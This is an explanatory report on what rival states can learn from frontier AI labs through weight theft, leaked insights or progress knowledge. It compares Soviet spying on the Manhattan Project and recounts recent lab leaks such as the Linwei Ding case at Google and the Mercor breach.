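# Secrecy at AI labs and what rival states can learn

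## What AI labs keep secret and who wants it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. People in the field call these companies labs and their most advanced systems frontier models. Like any technology company, a lab keeps much of what it knows from its competitors. Governments now treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, so labs also have to think about foreign intelligence services. Visibility here means how much a rival state can learn about a lab by any route, from a stolen file to a company blog post. How visible are labs now, and will they stay that way?

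What a rival state can learn depends heavily on what it is after. It might want a working copy of a model, the know-how to build one, or an accurate idea of how far the lab has got, and it could obtain any of these without the others. To see why, it helps to know roughly how a lab makes and sells a model.

### How a lab makes and sells a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a design called the architecture. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next fragment of some text, and software measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Once the model has trained on trillions of words, its weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else. Further training on worked examples and rated answers shapes how the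 model responds to people.

Training a model takes compute, or processing power, which comes from specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics chip running for a year). It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are long out of date. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says the compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

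Inference means running the finished model, with chips using its weights to compute output text from input text. Each use is cheap. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. But a popular service still needs a large number of chips because so many people use it at once.

Most customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the lab's servers and get answers back without receiving the weights. A rival's engineers can open accounts too, and can use the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The API also makes the weights harder to protect. Customers expect the service to work at all hours, so the lab has to keep the weights on machines connected to the outside world and can't store them only offline.

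### What a rival gains from weights, insights or progress knowledge

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. An algorithmic insight (or algorithmic secret) is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Progress knowledge is knowledge of how far a lab has got, what it is training and what it plans, but not the means to copy any of it.

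Suppose a lab called Larch has just finished training Larch-4, which is a year ahead of any model in a rival country.

Suppose the rival's spies copy the weights and learn nothing else. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive, although getting it out of a monitored network is harder. According to RAND, the rival then needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture, which it might work out from the structure of the weights. It can then run Larch-4 without Larch's usage rules or monitoring, and train it further for its own purposes. The rival avoids needing a research team, months of work and most of the cost of developing the model.

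A rival with a copy of Larch-4's weights can't make Larch-5. It has neither the training data nor the engineers who built Larch-4, and it knows only the parts of Larch's method that an expert can infer from the weights. A shortage of chips would also limit how many users it can serve or how many copies of the model it can run. At the field's recent pace, Larch-4 will be outdated within a year or two.

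Suppose the weights stay at Larch, but a Larch researcher tells a rival over dinner about a way of selecting training data that halves the compute Larch needs. The explanation takes two sentences, and Toner notes that algorithmic secrets often take no more than that. The rival doesn't get a new model, but it can apply the method to every model it trains from then on, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had obtained it before its inventors published it would not have gained a working system, but could have improved every language model it trained afterward.

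All of this assumes that the rival can act on what it learns, which requires its own chips and data, and engineers who can manage a long training run. A state without these can do little more than pass the secret to a better-equipped ally or use it to fix one particular weakness.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two years at that rate is three halvings, so by a rough calculation, a lab with a two-year lead in know-how would need an eighth of its rival's compute for the same result. A rival that stole the whole lead would close that gap without buying more chips. The real gain from spying should be a good deal smaller, because no thief gets everything and part of the historical improvement came from openly published research.

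Finally, suppose the rival obtains only Larch's plans for the year. From these it learns that Larch-4 is finished but unreleased, that it already does a third of Larch's programming, and that a training run five times larger begins in March. This doesn't help the rival build a model, because it still has to find Larch's methods for itself and has no more chips, datasets or engineers than before. But it can now base its decisions on Larch's real timetable. It might put more money into its own programme, propose talks, conclude that the danger is further off than it had feared, or, in the extreme case, try to sabotage the March run.

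The categories overlap. News that an idea works is a hint about what to try, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Distillation doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. Toner points out that it can't steal a whole model. It mostly supplies training data, which lets a developer shorten or skip some of the work.

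### Who is trying to get it

The public evidence consists of company statements, government accusations and press reports based on unnamed sources, which don't all deserve equal trust.

Anthropic gave one of the firmest accounts in its filing with the US securities regulator before its stock market listing in November 2026. The company wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it, and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but the sentence about false identities describes something that has already happened. It does not identify who sent the applicants.

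Constantin also summarizes a Financial Times investigation into how the labs are responding. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses the company's Superintelligence Lab. These precautions are good evidence that the companies fear theft, but much weaker evidence that any has occurred.

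In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI alleged that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Toner had told senators in April that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep up. She said it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that they only steal.

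In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee who, prosecutors allege, had hidden an encrypted recorder in an executive conference room at the company's headquarters. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the room regularly hosted discussions of proprietary research, product plans and business opportunities. OpenAI found no sign that the man had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A hidden microphone is well suited to picking up insights and progress knowledge, but not to stealing several terabytes of model weights. The man is charged with intercepting conversations, and the charge carries no finding that he worked for a foreign state, although the US Director of National Intelligence spoke of "foreign threats" when commenting on the arrest.

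### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report provides the field's standard terms for how capable a spy is. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and the labs. They sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. They also defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the operational capacity of the same number.

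| Level | Resources for one operation | Example of an attacker | Aim of the matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for any company with a weak spot | Likely to stop most opportunistic professionals |
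| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | A disgruntled senior researcher | Likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4, SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | Likely to stop most standard operations by leading states |
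| OC5, SL5 | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with state access built up over decades | A leading power's spy service on one of its few top-priority operations | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

The budget rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5, and the assurance in the last column gets noticeably weaker. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper half of the scale is therefore informed judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up a similar scale for algorithmic insights, but neither scale covers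 progress knowledge.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (SL3). Its sources for the rating were two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that neither was fully at SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The exact rating is uncertain, but Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it believed no leading developer had reached the required standard.

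If RAND's matching of attackers to defences is about right, an OC4 operation could breach a lab at SL3, and the most capable states can each mount more than a hundred such operations a year. A government could therefore breach the lab without making it a special priority. This does not prove that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. But the lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

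### Leaks that erase a lead, secrecy that breeds fear

One concern is that a rival can steal, for the price of an intelligence operation, what a company or country spent years and billions of dollars developing. RAND's ceiling for an OC4 operation is $10 million, about a twentieth of what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train. Anyone who thinks it matters which country leads in AI has reason to want the labs tightly secured.

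The opposite concern is that lockdown leaves rival states guessing. A government that can't tell how far Larch has got must plan on an estimate, and a cautious defence ministry will tend to choose an alarming one. The government may then rush its own programme and skimp on safety, or attack a project that was nowhere near a breakthrough. The problem is most serious under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, because a state can't easily time such a threat against work it can't see. It is less clear whether more visibility would calm rivals, since a state that learns it is a year behind could well be more frightened than one that only suspects it.

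In principle, a lab could satisfy both concerns by guarding its weights and insights while staying open about its progress. Toner recommends something close to this. She asks labs to disclose more about their test results and how far they use AI to automate their own research, which she says overlaps very little with trade secrets. Her audience was American, and some of this disclosure would go only to the US government or to auditors. But companies, she told the senators, now share information about the pace of progress at their own discretion and on their own schedule, and some of the models they use internally are unreleased. Rivals learn about a lab's progress partly from what it chooses to show and otherwise from people who know both its methods and its plans. A lab that restricts who may talk to whom in order to protect an insight will therefore usually hide its progress too.

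## Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it and divided the work so that most people knew only their own part. His security officers read mail and listened to telephone calls, but as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015), they caught no spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. At least four people who worked there passed information to the Soviet Union. Historians have since read records from both countries, so they can compare what the spies delivered with how Soviet scientists used it.

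### The two routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split other atoms. This causes an explosion only if enough of the right material stays together for long enough.

An atomic bomb can use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Separating it took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists can extract it much more cheaply.

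A uranium-235 bomb is simple to design because it only has to fire one piece of uranium into another. This method fails with plutonium from a reactor because some of the atoms split on their own (spontaneous fission), releasing neutrons that start the reaction before the pieces have fully come together. Los Alamos solved the problem with implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides at once.

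### What Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass passed on

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He began passing secrets from the British bomb project to the Soviet Union in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. The Stanford historian David Holloway considers Fuchs's warning about spontaneous fission in plutonium very important, because Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure and did not know about the problem (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). In June 1945 Fuchs sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. His material included a sketch showing the bomb's components and main dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*.

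Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was nineteen and the youngest scientist at Los Alamos when he offered his services to Soviet representatives in New York in 1944. He too described the plutonium bomb, and he supplied information on separating uranium and purifying plutonium. Much of this overlapped with what Fuchs sent. The overlap was useful because Moscow worried that the FBI might plant a false design, and it could now compare accounts from two men who didn't know about each other's spying.

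David Greenglass worked at Los Alamos as an Army machinist from August 1944 to February 1946. Through his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg and a courier, Harry Gold, he passed on rough sketches of the moulds for the implosion explosives. He also handed over part of a triggering mechanism. He saw far less of the design than a theoretical physicist did, so his drawings were less useful than what a physicist could provide.

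### How Soviet scientists used it

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, could show the stolen papers to almost nobody, so he passed on their contents by proposing promising lines of research and suggesting ideas in seminars. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Kurchatov gained a great reputation for scientific intuition this way, and that many scientists believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov wrote that espionage let the programme "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

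The Soviet team still had to redo much of the work. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had brought Fuchs into the British project, reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He recounts that Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, had his group check everything because they couldn't be sure Fuchs was reliable. They then built a near copy of the American plutonium bomb. Khariton later told Holloway that they were under pressure to finish quickly and had information about that design.

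The spies also reported on the Allies' progress, but Soviet leaders were slow to act. In October 1941 Moscow received a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years, but did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In 1945 agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was about four times as large. Stalin therefore knew roughly how far the Americans had got, but he made the bomb his top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August.

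American secrecy itself had given the Soviets an early clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

After the war, Moscow also learned from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had. Carnegie Quarterly puts the American stockpile at nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to threaten the Soviet Union seriously. Knowing this probably made it easier for Stalin to take a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe.

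### How much time the spying saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Holloway estimates in his book that without espionage the test would probably have happened in 1951 or 1952, two to three years later. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, estimates in his collection of documents on the test that espionage sped up the work by "a year or two" (Burr 2009).

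Holloway does not give a higher estimate of how much the spying helped because Soviet physicists were already good. By 1941, Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, relying partly on a paper that Peierls had published openly. People who could do that calculation could also understand the information Fuchs sent, and Holloway thinks they would have built a bomb without it, but more slowly.

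Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much the spies helped the Soviet project, because Soviet scientists repeated the work independently. Most of the labour of building a bomb goes into making the uranium-235 or plutonium. The spies supplied some information on those processes, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of this themselves. The estimate is harder still because in August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that gave Soviet engineers a general guide to its methods.

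The plutonium problem provides a rough check on the estimates. American scientists discovered it in 1944, once they had plutonium from a reactor, and took about a year to make implosion work. The Soviet Union had no production reactor until June 1948. Without the spies' warning, Kurchatov's team would probably have discovered the problem around then and begun serious work on implosion several years later than it did. The uranium route was no faster, since the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. A first test between 1950 and 1952 therefore looks plausible, which fits Holloway's estimate reasonably well.

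People were already arguing about the value of atomic secrets in the late 1940s. Many American scientists held that the only important secret had been that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Groves and the better-informed generals expected other countries to get the bomb eventually, but wanted to delay them and raise their costs by making them reinvent a large number of industrial tricks. Wellerstein thinks both sides had a point, because they disagreed about what secrecy was for.

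The hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, is a partial test of what Soviet scientists could do alone. Fuchs had reported on one American meeting about it, but the ideas discussed there were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Soviet Union still tested a 400-kiloton device of its own design in August 1953. But by then it had laboratories and reactors that earlier spying had helped it build sooner.

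### What the spies couldn't supply

In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would find enough uranium. A Soviet mission had located about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on his first experimental reactor. This lucky find may have sped up that stage of the work by about as much as all the spying sped up the project, according to the lower estimates.

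Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the Soviet programme in some way. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium, and over 200,000 more were building plants. Even with the American design, Kurchatov missed his first target date of 1947 by two years. His engineers had trouble producing plutonium and had to shut down their first production reactor for a long period.

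### How the access ended

Defectors did the first serious damage to the spy networks. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left with documents that exposed a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. Two months later Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had run agents for Moscow, went to the FBI. Soviet intelligence broke off contact with many of its American sources. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which required background investigations for people with access to atomic secrets. But Fuchs escaped notice, returned to Britain that year and kept passing information until early 1949.

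American codebreakers eventually caught Fuchs. In 1943 the US Army had started a project, later called Venona, to read intercepted Soviet intelligence telegrams. By the end of 1946 its staff could read parts of messages about the Manhattan Project, and in 1949 investigators matched details about one agent to Fuchs's career. He confessed in January 1950. The FBI arrested Gold, Greenglass and the Rosenbergs over the following months.

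More than eight years had passed since Fuchs began spying, and the Soviet Union had already tested its bomb. Hall was never tried. The FBI had a good idea of what he had done, but Gold couldn't testify against him because Hall had used a different courier. Historians didn't publicly identify another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

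### How little the Americans saw

The United States had no source inside the Soviet programme comparable to Fuchs. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In October 1946 its analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

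The analysts had little evidence, because Soviet scientists had stopped publishing relevant work and the secret police guarded the plants. They based their estimates largely on uranium supplies. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the Western allies had bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, without allowing for stolen or published information or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

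The analysts had evidence to the contrary. From December 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is useful for making uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. By the CIA's calculations, this was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the geological surveys seemed to allow, but the analysts trusted the surveys.

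Another accurate report may have misled American officials. In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman, in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that a lack of progress had seriously disturbed the Soviet leadership the previous summer. Kurchatov was behind schedule, but the schedule had called for a bomb in 1947, so the delay did not mean that a bomb was far off.

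The Americans detected the test itself quickly. On 3 September 1949 a US Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust. The filters set off the monitoring system's 112th alert. The previous 111 all had natural causes, and Burr notes that the system had been operating routinely only since that spring. Further flights and laboratory analysis showed that the dust came from a plutonium bomb exploded in the last days of August. Truman announced the discovery on 23 September, which probably astonished Stalin. Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid spurring the American programme, and the news did help prompt a plan for a huge increase in US military spending. Spies in the British embassy then told Moscow how the Americans had detected the test.

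Air sampling could reveal a bomb only after it had exploded. From 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet military sites, until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. That August the United States recovered its first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures soon led American intelligence to lower its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers, from 50–100 in June 1961 to 10–25 that September, which eased a fear based on guesswork. Satellites could thus replace agents for anything big enough to photograph, but not for learning a bomb's design or what Soviet leaders had decided.

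### What carries over to AI labs

The warning about plutonium can be stated in one sentence, as can many algorithmic insights, and it was valuable because Soviet physicists knew how to use it. AI labs also have many insiders who understand the important ideas. Fuchs and Hall show that a trusted researcher can do more damage than an intruder, and that years may pass before anyone notices. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, draws on the physicists' arguments of the time over whether to keep fission research secret. He warns that, on the current course, China's leading AI efforts will in effect be in San Francisco and London.

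Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, because a rival that steals know-how still needs them in large numbers. The CIA's mistake shows that it is risky to judge a rival's progress by its supply of one scarce input. The Chinese lab DeepSeek made that risk clear to US officials in 2025.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Groves worked for a government at war and could censor his scientists' mail. AI labs are private firms whose employees can leave for a competitor, and the field still publishes much of its research, so a rival can learn a larger share of what it wants to know without spies. The biggest difference is that a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it, whereas the Soviet Union needed years of mining and reactor building before it could use Fuchs's description of the bomb.

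## Leaks from inside American AI companies

No American AI company has confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a frontier model. The leaks that have become public since 2023 involve other things, such as researchers' conversations, data-centre designs and training data. In one case, US prosecutors convinced a jury that the thief meant to help the Chinese government, but the judge threw out that part of the verdict.

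### The intruder in OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Two people familiar with the incident described it anonymously to The New York Times in 2024, and The Star also ran the newspaper's account, under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

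The hacker therefore got algorithmic insights and probably some progress knowledge, but no weights. Researchers on a forum like this explain what worked, what failed and what they want to try next, often more plainly than they would in a paper. The timing made the messages more valuable, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and competitors would have liked to know how the company had built it.

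OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security. Outsiders learned of it more than a year later, and only because the two people talked. heise online's *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI* pointed out that it was still unclear how the hacker had got in, how long the hacker had been reading, and how OpenAI knew the hacker was a private individual.

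If the hacker was a private individual, as OpenAI believed, that is only partly reassuring. A lone hacker belongs at OC1 or OC2, the lowest levels on RAND's scale of attacker capability, so a foreign intelligence agency could presumably have read the same forum and left fewer traces. A private individual can also pass material to a foreign government, as Theodore Hall did.

The intrusion led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, to send the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company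 disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissal. OpenAI was reportedly rated SL3 at best more than three years after the intrusion, which supports Aschenbrenner on security.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Court records describe a theft at Google in much more detail. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national with permanent residence in the United States, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He pasted material from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

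The figures for what he took vary widely because they count different things. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment. After the trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, puts the figure at more than 2,000 pages. The lower page count probably covers only the documents behind the charges.

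The files describe how Google makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs, and the machines and software built around them. Two concern Google's systems for graphics chips, which it buys from another company. The other two concern a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

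The files Ding took concern the infrastructure for training models and include neither a model nor training methods, so they count as algorithmic insight only in the broad sense. They would be most useful to a company that had thousands of chips but no good way to run them together, or to one designing its own AI chips. Prosecutors said that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with these tasks.

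Ding was also looking for work in China. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, emailed him about a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time). Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings with Rongshu's potential investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In a document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group that November, the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

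Google had tools that might have caught Ding early. It logged employees' file transfers, and a data loss prevention system monitored some of the traffic leaving its network. But Google did not question him until December 2023, after he had uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the thousand files he had taken earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

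Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Investigators then searched his network history and found the old uploads. They also saw security footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

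The main theft went undiscovered for nineteen months, although Google's records contained the proof. Ding gave himself away by advertising. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree". A spy who gave the same files to an intelligence officer and went back to work might have stayed at Google for years.

In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they had failed to show this. He acquitted Ding of economic espionage but upheld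 the seven theft convictions, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports.

The ruling depended on dates. Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but most of the evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state came from the second half of 2023, when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and Zhisuan planned to sell services to government agencies. At an earlier hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that he could have had the plan from the start. Ding had also downloaded the files to his laptop in December 2023, when his interest in state customers was well documented, but the judge did not think prosecutors had presented that download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer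 said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences. The acquittal shows only that prosecutors did not prove Ding wanted to help the Chinese government when he took the files.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution to Google and a fine that is tiny compared with what such designs cost to develop. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing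 secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a Chinese start-up programme called MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to the programme. It alleged that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department also said that MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry says that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

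The courts have established that Ding stole the files and planned to profit from them in China, but not that anyone in the Chinese government received them. It is also unclear how far Zhisuan got with copying Google's platform. But Ding had the files for well over a year and spent several months of it in China, so nobody can rule out that other people have copies.

### The breach at Mercor

Labs also share secrets with their suppliers. Mercor, a start-up that investors value at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

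In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that companies use to connect their software to AI models. This was a supply chain attack, in which victims install the attacker's code as part of a product they trust. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that the attack affected thousands of companies and that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the breach at Mercor. Mercor acknowledged the breach within weeks, a much shorter delay than in the Ding case.

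TechCrunch reporters saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data. It included material referring to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and videos that seemed to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Former Mercor workers soon sued. By 23 April the company faced at least seven class actions, with claims that the breach had exposed job interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor told The Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputed the lawsuits' "speculative claims", as PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports.

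The labs worried instead that the hackers might have learned how the labs train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, two sources told WIRED for *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated. In April it was still unclear whether the hackers had obtained any lab's methods.

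Suppose Larch orders ten thousand worked tax cases from a supplier like Mercor, each with instructions for grading an AI's answer. A thief who copies the order learns that Larch wants its next model to do accounting, which is progress knowledge. The grading instructions show how Larch turns an accountant's judgement into something a model can train on, which is an algorithmic insight. The thief can also use the finished cases as training data. Larch could lose all of this even if it guards its own network well, because the files are on the supplier's computers.

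Hackers can sell or publish what they steal, and a foreign intelligence service could then get it without breaking in. Lapsus$ is not a government agency, and the public reports don't identify a state that received the data it stole.

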